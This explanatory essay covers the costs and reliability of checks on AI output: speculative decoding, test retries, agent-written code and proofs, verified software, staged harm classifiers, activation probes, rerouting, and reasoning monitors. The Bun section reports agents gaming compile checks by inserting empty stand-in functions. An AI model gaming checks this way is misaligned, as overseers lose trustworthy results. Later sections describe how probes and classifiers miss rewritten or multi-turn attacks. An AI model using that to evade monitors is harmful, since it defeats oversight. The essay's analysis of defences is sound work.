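A language model normally runs once for every token it writes. In each run, the hardware loads the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic, so part of the processor sits idle. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one run by calculating the probabilities at every position in parallel.

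*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) gives a rule for accepting a draft model's tokens without changing the large model's output distribution. If the draft model gave its proposed token probability q and the large model gives it probability p, the system accepts the token with probability min(1, p/q). At the first rejection, it discards that token and everything after it, then draws a replacement from the large model's probabilities minus the draft model's, with negative values set to zero and the rest scaled to total 1. If it accepts every proposed token, it draws one more from the large model.

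Suppose the only possible next tokens are "yes" and "no". The large model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the draft model gives them 90% and 10%. The draft model proposes "yes" 90% of the time and the system accepts two-thirds of those proposals, so "yes" appears 60% of the time. The draft model proposes "no" the other 10% of the time, and the system always accepts it. The system also replaces every rejected "yes" with "no", which happens 30% of the time. So "no" appears 40% of the time, and both tokens appear as often as they would if the large model worked alone.

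The result holds however bad the draft model is. The system therefore keeps all of the large model's faults, and any error rate that a developer has measured for the large model still applies. This means the system meets the equal-safety baseline without any labelled questions.

The draft model affects only the speed. Let a be the average probability of accepting a token, g the number of tokens drafted per round, and c the time for one run of the draft model as a fraction of one run of the large model. If every token has the same independent chance of acceptance, then

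speed-up = (1 − a^(g+1)) / ((1 − a)(g × c + 1))

With a = 0.8, g = 4 and c = 0.05, each round yields 3.36 tokens on average and takes as long as 1.2 runs of the large model, so the system is about 2.8 times as fast as the large model alone. Doubling the draft to eight tokens raises the speed-up only to 3.1 times, because the later tokens are often discarded after an earlier one is rejected. In tests on translation and summarisation with an 11-billion-parameter model, Leviathan and colleagues measured speed-ups of 2 to 3 times. They calculate that even a table of which word tends to follow which, with about 20% of its tokens accepted, would give a speed-up of 1.25 times.

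Speculative decoding saves time but increases total arithmetic, because the large model evaluates every drafted token, including those after a rejection, which are discarded. In the four-token example, total arithmetic rises by a factor of about 1.5 if the draft model needs 5% as much arithmetic per token as the large one. With eight tokens, it rises by a factor of 2.2. A provider that serves many users at once already batches their requests, which leaves less of the processor idle. If arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, settings that would otherwise make generation 2.8 times as fast could make each token 1.5 times as expensive.

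Recent measurements confirm that the formula overestimates the saving on busy servers. *Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested several versions of the method on vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. It notes that earlier evaluations relied on research prototypes and unrealistically small batches. On vLLM, performance fell well short of the theoretical limit, and the large model's checking took up most of the time. The value of c is also hard to determine in practice, according to *When RL Meets Adaptive Speculative Training* (2026), because it varies with the hardware and how the server groups requests. *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (2026) adds that a better draft model may not produce a net saving even if it raises the acceptance rate, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and the size of the large model. An operator therefore has to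 measure the saving on its own traffic.

### Tests and retries

Software tests are a more familiar kind of check. A model writes a program, the system runs the tests, and if any of them fails the model tries again. A producer that succeeds on a share s of its attempts needs 1/s attempts on average, so with a perfect check

cost per accepted answer = (generation + check) / s

A producer that charges 2 cents per answer and is right 40% of the time can be cheaper to use than one that charges 30 cents and is right 90% of the time. If each check costs 1 cent, an accepted answer costs an average of 3/0.4 = 7.5 cents from the first producer and 31/0.9 ≈ 34 cents from the second, more than four times as much.

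Most tests are imperfect, however. If a test passes a share f of wrong answers, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is (1 − s)f / (s + (1 − s)f). The table shows this share when f is 10%.

| | 2-cent producer | 30-cent producer |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that are right | 40% | 90% |
| Cost per accepted answer, perfect check | 7.5 cents | 34.4 cents |
| Cost per accepted answer, f = 10% | 6.5 cents | 34.1 cents |
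| Accepted answers that are wrong, f = 10% | 13% | 1.1% |

The weaker check makes the cheap producer look even cheaper, because some of its wrong answers now count as successes. But if each accepted wrong answer causes a loss of more than about $2.30, the 30-cent producer costs less overall. To match the 30-cent producer's error rate, the cheap producer would need a check that passes only 0.7% of wrong answers. The developer could spend almost 12 cents per attempt on that check before losing the cost advantage. A cheaper producer thus needs a better check, but may still cost less overall if such a check exists.

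The value of f also depends on the producer. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) selected programs using the ordinary tests from two coding benchmarks, then checked those programs with much more thorough tests. Weaker models were more likely to write programs that passed the first tests and failed the second, and some of these models could not match GPT-4o with any number of retries. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) seems to find the opposite, that stronger models' wrong answers pass a fixed check more often. Both can be true if a strong model makes fewer mistakes but its mistakes are more convincing. In the example, even if the check passed every wrong answer from the 30-cent producer, 10% of its accepted answers would be wrong, still below the cheap producer's 13%. A developer who changes models should measure f again. Adding AI judges may not help, as *Sample, Mix,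 or Verify?* also found that a larger panel can accept more wrong answers if its members miss the same errors.

The formula assumes that every task is equally hard. Suppose instead that the cheap producer always solves 40 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 60. After one attempt each, the check has accepted 40 right answers and 6 wrong ones. If the system allows ten attempts, the retries cost money but add no right answers. They raise the number of accepted wrong answers to about 39, which is about half of all accepted answers.

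Another attempt is worth making if the expected value of a right answer exceeds the cost of the attempt plus the expected loss from accepting a wrong one. If a right answer is worth 50 cents and accepting a wrong one costs $2, the 2-cent producer should try again only while its chance of success on that task is above 33%. With a perfect check, that threshold falls to 6%. Each failure suggests that the task may be hard and so lowers the estimated chance of success, which means the producer should give up much sooner when the check is imperfect.

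Exact checks are most valuable when right answers are rare. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) collected 10,000 answers to each problem in a set of mathematics problems, and for many problems only a small fraction were correct. Choosing the most common answer often failed on these problems, whereas an exact check needs just one correct answer. Generating enough attempts can still be expensive. At 3 cents per attempt, an answer that appears once in 10,000 tries costs $300 on average.

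A few hard tasks can also use up the whole budget. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) tested two ways of dividing a fixed number of attempts among 1,319 arithmetic problems, using a small Llama model and a perfect check. With an average of one attempt per problem, the model solved 33.6% of the problems when it stayed on each one until it succeeded, and 81.3% when it moved on after a failure and returned later. With three attempts per problem, the difference nearly disappeared (98.3% against 99.0%).

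*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) compares language models with each other and with human experts by the expected cost of one correct solution. Small models gave the largest savings on basic tasks, while complex problems needed reasoning models. Common ways of spending more computing on each answer usually raised this cost, and better models did more to lower it, so retrying is not a general substitute for a capable model.

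Checks can also reject right answers, which wastes attempts. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 faults in the checks for one set of programming tasks, of which 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. The researchers had at first blamed the model in all but one case. In one case, three models produced identical currency figures that differed from the reference answer because the reference included a scale factor the task had never mentioned, a fault that retrying could not fix.

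### The Bun port

Bun is a program for running JavaScript code, with more than 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated its 535,496 lines of code in 11 days from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, supervised up to 64 Claude agents at a time. He works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a pre-release version of Fable 5.

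Bun already had a test suite that makes over a million checks. The team had written it in TypeScript rather than Zig, so the suite could test the new version without changes to the tests. Other agents reviewed the code with instructions to look for mistakes, and Sumner read much of it. Sumner merged the new version only after it had passed the suite on all six platforms, with no tests skipped or deleted.

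The work cost about $165,000 at list prices, plus Sumner's time. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, which comes to $750,000 at an assumed $250,000 per engineer. But Sumner also writes that the team would never have attempted this and would realistically have kept fixing bugs one by one. Compared with that alternative, the tests made a worthwhile project affordable but did not reduce existing spending. The cost comparison also leaves out the years of work that had gone into the tests.

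The agents sometimes satisfied a check without doing the job. When Sumner asked them to make the code compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. Sumner then told the reviewers to reject such workarounds, but 19 known faults still got through, though all have since been fixed. One cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. After the merge, the team added 11 rounds of security review and round-the-clock testing with generated inputs, so assurance took more than the original test suite.

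### Computer-checked proofs

A proof checker comes much closer to catching every error. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, and its core program, called the kernel, verifies every step. Lean applies the same rules to any proof, whoever wrote it, while a referee has to understand a proof to trust it.

In August 2026, Anthropic used dozens of Claude agents to write the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The agents took 11 days and wrote 13 million lines. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally suggested priorities but wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem.

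The agents made many mistakes. Their first attempts failed because they lost track of the project, and they succeeded only after moving to a platform with a shared map of the theorems. On the third day, one agent based its plan on a false claim about modular functions until another agent pointed out the error. A mistake like this wastes computing time, but it cannot lead to a false theorem being accepted, because the kernel would reject any proof that depended on it. The agents also checked each other's statements before trying to prove them, so they spent less time on false ones.

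Anthropic reports that the Fermat proof took about six billion output tokens, which would cost a customer $300,000 at Fable 5's price of $50 per million. Output made up only about a fifth of the bill for the Bun port at the same price, so with a similar mix of tokens the proof would have cost about $1.4 million. This estimate is rough because Anthropic used an internal model. Mathematicians had expected the job to take years, and a community project had been working on it since 2024.

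An even larger proof followed in October, that of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by the company's engineers and mathematicians, produced a complete Lean version of 43.1 million lines in 24 days. The work uncovered 34 noteworthy problems in the published record that Axiom had to resolve, so the check also found errors in the work of human experts.

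*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors. Even if all of them had worked on each of the 24 days, the total would be about two person-years, not counting preparation. An earlier team of 15 people needed six years to formalise just one major part, the Feit–Thompson theorem, according to *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026), an article in China Science Daily. People could therefore write Lean proofs before, but doing so took too much labour for most of mathematics.

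Lean itself can contain bugs. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, presents a tiny bogus proof that Lean accepted. A function for cutting up text returned an empty string under Lean's logical definition but the whole text when compiled. Those two results contradict each other, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The trick works only with a setting that trusts Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, and Lean lists that extra assumption when a user asks what a proof depends on. Anthropic's proof uses only the three standard assumptions, and two independent checkers confirmed it. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days. Still, agents that make huge numbers of attempts may stumble on flaws that a careful mathematician would never trigger, so a second checker is worth running.

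### Verified code at Amazon

Proofs can also make it safe to use faster code. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has an authorization engine that decides about a billion times a second whether a request may access a customer's data. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues describe in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* how Amazon replaced it. They wrote a specification, an exact mathematical description of what the engine should do, and proved that a new, heavily optimised program always follows it. Amazon deployed the program in 2024, and it makes decisions three times as fast as the old one. AWS's *An unexpected discovery* reports a smaller speed-up, of 50%. Either speed-up matters at this scale. If each decision had taken 10 microseconds of processor time, the old engine would have kept 10,000 processor cores busy, and a threefold speed-up would free about 6,700 of them.

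*Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, by Brooker and Desai, reports that engineers optimised the widely used RSA encryption method, raising its throughput by up to 94% on one of Amazon's own chips, and proved that the faster code was correct. Before AWS used such proofs, changes to encryption code often needed months of review. AWS also says that it now updates a key part of its S3 storage service every one to two months, instead of every three or four, after engineers wrote a specification and used it to look for bugs.

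These are Amazon's own accounts, and they do not separate the effect of the proofs from that of rewriting old code. An unverified rewrite might have been just as fast, but the relevant comparison is with what Amazon would have been willing to release without the proofs. Brooker and Desai say that formal checks let naturally cautious engineers make bolder design choices.

The proofs took a lot of work in the authorization project, which lasted four years and needed 13,127 lines of specification, proof and descriptions of Java libraries for 2,751 lines of working code. Brooker and Desai consider proof worthwhile for critical security boundaries, but say that the tools are hard to learn and need specialised expertise. A narrower proof can take much less work. AWS spent 18 person-days proving one property of Cedar, its language for access rules. AI agents that write proofs should reduce the work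 further, although someone still has to decide what to prove.

A proof covers only what is in its specification, which can be difficult to get right. Amazon wanted its new authorization engine to behave exactly like the old one, so throughout 2023 it ran both on real requests and compared their decisions. This revealed unusual cases in which the specification did not match the old engine. The proofs could not have found these errors, because the code correctly followed the wrong specification. The team needed eight versions before the two engines agreed on 10¹⁵ requests. Testing and validation took about a third of the project's total effort.

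Fermat's Last Theorem was easy to specify, because its statement fits on one line and Anthropic could compare it automatically with the version in Lean's standard library. Most of what people ask of AI systems is much harder to specify. Engineers can prove that a small neural network in an aircraft stays within numerical limits, but nobody has an exact definition of a harmless answer to a question about viruses.

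## Screening harmful requests in stages and rerouting the flagged ones

Nobody can define harmful requests exactly, so developers screen for them with classifiers that estimate how likely a request or an answer is to cause harm. Very few requests are harmful, but developers have to pay to screen every request to find those few.

A second language model makes a good but expensive classifier. If it is about as capable as the model it monitors, it can double the cost of each request, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). Smaller classifiers cost less but can still be expensive. Anthropic's first "constitutional classifiers", from 2025, added 23% to the computing needed to run the model, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). They are called constitutional because Anthropic writes a constitution,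 a list of rules about which content to allow and which to block, and trains the classifier on synthetic examples based on those rules.

OpenAI has used a reasoning model that reads a written policy and works out whether content breaks it. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that this used up to 16% of total computing in some launches. That is up to 19% on top of all other computing, so OpenAI's figure is closer to Anthropic's than it looks. The company often starts a launch with strict policies and a lot of computing, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks. Changing a policy is also faster than retraining a classifier, which lowers the fixed cost of each revision.

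Anthropic's first classifiers also refused 0.38% of real traffic, or 3,800 requests per million. If answering a request costs 1 cent, the extra computing costs $2,300 per million requests. Assuming nearly all the refused requests were harmless, if each refusal loses the company more than about 60 cents in business, the refusals cost more than the extra computing.

### Why the first check can be weak

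A developer can reduce the computing bill by screening requests in stages. The cheapest version would start with a probe, a very small program that reads the model's internal calculations. A small classifier would then check only the requests the probe flags, and a larger one would make the final decision on those that remain flagged. The systems that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have described use only two stages.

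Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful, and a small classifier flags 100,000 requests, including 99 of the harmful ones. If it refused everything it flagged, it would turn away 99,901 harmless requests, about one in ten. But if it passes the flagged requests to a larger classifier that blocks only 500, nearly all the harmless ones are answered as usual. The small classifier's false alarms then use extra computing time instead of driving customers away.

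This makes the small classifier's task much easier, because it can flag a tenth of all traffic to catch 99% of harmful requests, whereas a classifier working alone would have to catch as many while flagging only 0.05%. Its misses matter more than its false alarms, because a request it fails to flag never reaches the larger classifier. If the larger one detects 95% of the harmful requests it receives, the system stops 0.99 × 0.95 = 94% of them. Anthropic accordingly set its small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from its internal safety tests.

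The cost follows the same formula as a cascade of answering models. Let the cost of running the large classifier on all traffic be 1. Anthropic's small classifier cost about a third as much and escalated about 10% of exchanges (an exchange is a request together with its answer), so the staged system cost

0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43

At these prices, staging would save money as long as the small classifier escalated less than two-thirds of the traffic. The small classifier accounts for 77% of the remaining cost, so halving the escalations would only reduce the total from 0.43 to 0.38. Saving much more would require a cheaper way to do the first screening of all traffic.

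For topics such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to find relevant content, which the reasoning model then reviews. In some cases the model reviews an answer after the user has received it, which avoids a delay but lets the user briefly see anything harmful.

### Activation probes

A probe reuses computation the model has already done. When a language model processes a token, each layer produces thousands of numbers, called activations, which encode information about the text so far. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, and a high total means the text is probably harmful. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

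*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, earlier work at Anthropic by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, showed that such checks can be useful while needing little computing. Linear probes added almost no computing and performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size. Retraining only the main model's final layer gave a better detector than a separate classifier a quarter of the main model's size.

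The later probe had to score an answer while the model was still writing it, so that the system could stop a harmful one partway through. This made training harder, because each example had only one label for the whole exchange. If two exchanges had the same harmless opening and only one turned harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% score throughout that opening.

To avoid this, Anthropic's researchers weighted each token by the exponential of its score. A token that scores 2 counts about 150 times as much as one that scores −3, so the opening hardly affects training. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens, which prevents a single odd word from triggering the probe. With both changes, the probe caught more harmful answers than with either alone. It nearly matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but flagged more harmless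 scientific requests.

The mistakes of the probe and the Haiku classifier were also more independent of each other than those of two separate classifiers, so combining their scores helped more than adding another classifier. In the production system, the probe selects the exchanges that the Haiku classifier reads, and the probe's score then counts for 55% of the final verdict on them.

### What staging saved

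Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. The table shows how much computing each one used relative to the previous generation of classifiers, how often paid testers found a serious failure, and what share of real traffic the system refused. A failure was serious if one approach got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

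| System | Relative computing cost | Serious failures per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

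The paper's headline result is that the system with a probe costs about 40 times less than the single classifier. However, that classifier was 50% more expensive than the previous generation, and the system with a probe costs about 29 times less than that generation.

Staging explains only part of the reduction. Before any staging, the newer Haiku classifier and a more efficient software pipeline cut the cost by about a factor of 3, from 150 to about 50. Adding the small classifier, a second language model, cut it by a further factor of 1.8, to 27.8. (The rounded figures of a third and 10% imply a factor of 2.3, so some of the published numbers must be approximate or leave out overheads.) Using the probe instead of the small classifier cut the cost from about 50 to 3.5, a factor of 14.

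When Anthropic ran the system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the Haiku classifier. If the previous generation added 23% to the model's computing, as the first published version did, the new system would add about 0.8%. This estimate is rough because the systems guarded different models.

The cheapest system, which uses the probe, refused 140 more requests per million than the system with two classifiers. If computing costs 1 cent per request, and under the same 23% assumption, it saves about $560 per million requests. The probe is therefore the better choice if each additional wrong refusal costs the company less than about $4. That is probably true for casual questions, but less likely when a refusal stops a business customer's software from working.

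The failure counts suggest that Anthropic did not reduce safety to achieve these savings, but the counts are very small. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the probe system and found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts. Even if the attempts were independent, one failure would be compatible with a true rate as high as 0.028 per 1,000, which is above the rate measured for the previous generation. The team also changed the test questions and payments between some rounds. Experts outside the bounty programme found general ways past the two-classifier system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The probe system therefore probably meets the equal-safety baseline, but the test cannot rule out that it is somewhat less safe.

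### Letting the model assess its own conversations

Anthropic has since added a check called self-assessment, which reuses even more of the model's work (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). After each answer, the system adds a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. The model replies in a few tokens with the type of harm, a priority for human review and a one-sentence explanation.

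This is cheap because the server caches the intermediate results from text it has already processed. Anthropic charges customers $0.20 per million cached tokens for Fable 5.2 and $8 per million new ones. At those prices, processing a 100,000-token conversation from scratch costs 80 cents, while reading it from the cache costs 2 cents, plus a fraction of a cent for the verdict. Anthropic's own costs are not public, but the ratio is probably similar.

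On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate would be far too high for refusing requests, because it would mean refusing 10,000 of every million harmless conversations. It is more acceptable for deciding what to investigate, especially if reviewers start with the highest priorities. Zhang and colleagues report that the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. But self-assessment runs after the model has answered, so it cannot replace a check that blocks harmful answers.

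### Google's probes and their blind spots

Google DeepMind uses probes on its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade in which the probe clears prompts with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify. The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The error bars overlap, so the two may be about equally accurate, but the difference in cost is too large to be noise.

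"Error" here is a weighted average in which a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as a missed attack. This weighting makes commercial sense because a service sees far more ordinary prompts than attacks, but a system can have a low error while missing many attacks. The table compares Flash with the probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for the cascade, each working alone.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Probe |
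|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged by mistake | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged by mistake | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Short attack prompts missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long attack prompts missed | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Attacks spread over several messages missed | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Attacks rewritten to avoid detection missed | 20.7% | 42.5% |
| Weighted error | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The probe matched or beat Flash on some kinds of prompt, but missed twice as many of the attacks written to avoid detection. Flash also missed a fifth of these attacks, so paying for the full language model would not have solved the problem. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. For an operator worried mainly about careless or unskilled misuse, the cheap system is close to an equal substitute. The case for it is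 much weaker against a determined attacker, who will look for whatever the probe misses.

Probes can also fail when ordinary conditions change, such as the length of the prompt. The simplest linear probe missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% of those in very long ones. Testing it only on short prompts would not have revealed this problem. Training on long prompts largely fixed it for a more complex probe, but made training 22 times as expensive. The researchers instead designed probes that pick out the most suspicious passage in a text, where earlier ones averaged over all of it. After training on short prompts, these handled long ones about as well as the complex probe trained on long prompts.

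### The fixed cost of a probe

A probe takes almost no compute to run, but a developer has to train a new one for each new model and each new type of harm. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) studied how much labelled data this takes by training probes on 20 open models, with between 32 and a million examples per probe. They measured error as 1 minus AUROC, so an error of 0.5 is chance and 0 is perfect.

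With plenty of labels, larger models gave better probes. For the Qwen2.5 family, on the task of telling true statements from false ones, the error was about

error = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

where N is the model's size in billions of parameters. Each doubling of the size cuts the error by 14%, so halving it takes a model about 23 times as large. In other families, doubling the size cut the error by between 7% and 24%.

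Probes on larger models also needed fewer labelled examples. A probe on the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) needed 8,200 examples to get halfway from chance to its best performance, while a probe on the largest (72 billion) needed only 240. If this pattern extends to the biggest commercial models, labelling should become a smaller part of the fixed cost F as models grow, though each new type of harm would still need its own examples.

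If a developer spends $10,000 on labels for each new model, the labels cost a thousandth of a cent per request over a billion requests. For a company that serves only a million, they cost a cent per request, as much as the answer in the earlier example. A small company is also more likely to run a small model, which needs more labels and gives a worse probe. If it rents a model from another provider, it usually cannot see the activations and has to rely on the provider's checks or pay for a separate classifier.

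*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) also uses stages, but builds them into the probe itself. The method starts with a linear probe and, only if the score is still uncertain, adds terms that combine several activations. In tests on four open models with up to 30 billion parameters, this worked about as well as calculating all the terms every time, while using little more compute on average than a linear probe. It needs no outside classifier, so it might suit a developer who cannot afford to run one.

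### Rerouting in Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 reroutes flagged requests to Opus 4.8 instead of refusing them. Refusing is simple, but the customer gets no answer, and most flagged requests may be harmless. According to SC Media, Fable 5's safeguards use the same two layers as Anthropic's earlier system, an activation probe followed by a classifier.

Whether customers lose or gain under rerouting depends on the baseline. Let q be the share of requests that the system reroutes from Fable to Opus, and let g be how much more an answer from Fable is worth than one from Opus. Compared with an unguarded Fable, customers lose q × g per request on average. Compared with having only Opus, they gain (1 − q) × g. If q is 5%, the gain is 19 times the loss, whatever the value of g. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same point in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that for most customers the alternative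 to Fable was Opus all of the time, not the restricted Mythos.

This comparison assumes that Anthropic would not have sold Fable to the public without the classifiers, as its restriction of Mythos Preview in April suggests. The suspension of Fable 5 in June fits the same pattern. Anthropic could earn nothing from the model for those few weeks without a better safeguard, and the model was back by 1 July with an additional classifier. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that this classifier blocked over 99% of attempts to use the bypass technique that had prompted the US export controls.

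Fable outperformed Opus on benchmarks even with rerouting. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 with its fallback scored four points above Opus 4.8 on an index that combines several tests. A later article from the same company, *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, reports that Fable with rerouting passed 22.0% of tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, while Opus alone passed 15.8%. Fable's pass rate was 22.8% on the tasks it answered itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on those the safeguards diverted to Opus.

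If the overall rate is a simple average over tasks, these figures imply that the safeguards diverted about 15% of them. Assuming that Fable would have done as well on the diverted tasks as on the others, rerouting lowered the score by at most about 0.8 points compared with an unguarded Fable. The guarded system was still 6.2 points ahead of Opus. The trade was therefore favourable, even on a test that triggered the safeguards at a higher rate than Anthropic's figure for ordinary use.

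The evidence links the safeguards to wider access but does not show that they lowered the price. Anthropic launched Fable 5 at less than half the price of Mythos Preview, and selling to the whole market does spread fixed costs over more requests. But Anthropic did not attribute the lower price to the safeguards in its announcement, and Mythos 5, which lacks some of them, cost the same as Fable 5. Cheaper computing or a more efficient model could explain the cut equally well.

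### What rerouting costs

Fable's fallback is the weaker model, so a rerouted question usually gets a worse answer, and any work Fable has already done on it may be wasted.

Anthropic bears part of that cost. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, explain that a customer does not pay for input if the classifiers block a request before Fable returns any output. Opus then has to process the conversation from the beginning because it cannot use Fable's cache. Storing a conversation for a new model normally costs at least 1.25 times the base input price, but Anthropic charges 0.1 times the base price for this switch, a discount of at least 92%.

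The remaining drawbacks affect customers. Once a conversation falls back to Opus, it stays there, so one false alarm can lower the quality of many later answers. Companies that build software on Fable also have to request the fallback with every call. If they forget it in one place, such as a retry button, flagged requests made there are refused. In a program with several agents, only the agent with the flagged request moves to Opus, which makes uneven results harder to trace.

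Rerouting affects some users much more than others. The under-5% figure is an average over all sessions, and at launch Fable sent almost all biology questions to Opus. For a biologist, q was close to 100%, so the gain over Opus was close to zero. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately chose to block nearly the whole subject rather than delay the model for everyone by weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier.

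Anthropic released that better classifier on 7 August, 59 days after Fable 5's launch. Its team had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. People could now ask Fable about symptoms or laboratory results with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional biology and drug development.

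The short life of each model version strengthens the case for broad blocking. Fable 5.1 replaced Fable 5 after twelve weeks. If Anthropic had waited for the August classifier, it would have lost about 70% of that period, or somewhat less after subtracting the June suspension. A crude check that is ready early can be more useful than a precise one that arrives when the model is nearly obsolete, as long as the crude check errs toward blocking too much.

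Customers also had to accept more data storage. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days to look for attacks that span many requests and to find false alarms. It says it uses the data only for safety. A company whose rules forbid outside storage would have had to stay with an older model, whatever its requests were about. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic is preparing a system that runs the monitoring on data stored by the customer. Until that is ready, eligible customers can use the model without data storage.

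Finally, the safeguards make the model harder to measure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions mentioned earlier, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved it from second place to 94th. Opus could have answered many of the blocked questions correctly, so the lower score probably reflects refusals that counted as wrong answers. Buyers who rely on such scores may choose another model. The problem also affects safety research, because researchers who test without the classifiers are studying a product the public cannot buy, while those who test with them learn little about what the underlying model can do.

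The current trigger rates are less clear. According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, the model's safeguards produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's at launch but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Anthropic had left a wider safety margin because the new model was better at hacking. A more precise classifier therefore does not always reduce interruptions, since the developer may use some of the improvement to guard a more capable model.

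According to the product page for Fable 5.2, many biology and cybersecurity queries still go to weaker models, but the page gives no rate. Flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also have safeguards, which reroute or block a narrow set of higher-risk requests, according to Anthropic's help page. That page gives no rate either. Security teams and life scientists can apply for looser safeguards after Anthropic verifies their identity, which should help the customers with the highest q. Without published rates, outsiders cannot calculate how much the average customer now loses to rerouting.

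### The cost of readable reasoning

Probes work on calculations that people cannot read. A developer can also monitor a reasoning model by reading the text it writes before it answers, which may show what it is trying to do. OpenAI found that better monitoring of this text can make the main model more expensive to run.

In December 2025, OpenAI reported that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. A developer can replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model can match the larger one's abilities, and a monitor can detect more of its misbehaviour, but it uses more computing in total. OpenAI calls this extra computing a "monitorability tax".

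Suppose the large model costs four times as much per token and writes 1,000 tokens, while the small model needs 6,000 tokens for the same task. The small model then costs 50% more for the task, and the monitor has to read six times as much text. Both c_s and m rise in the cost equation, and the developer hopes that r, the rate of harmful errors, falls enough to compensate.

If the switch adds 2 cents per task and a harmful error costs $50, it pays for itself only if it prevents more than one such error in every 2,500 tasks. If the developer would otherwise pay a person 50 cents to review each output, the extra 2 cents of computing would save money as long as the monitor is reliable enough to replace the reviewer.

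## Replacing routine human review: software agents and breast screening

A minute of human review at $30 an hour costs as much as having Claude Opus 5.5 read about 125,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Human reviewers are therefore often the most expensive part of a system with safeguards, even if they spend only seconds on each case. They also cause delays, since an agent that needs approval at midnight may sit idle until morning.

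A check can reduce this expense by deciding which cases a person has to see:

review cost = cases × share referred × minutes per case × cost per minute

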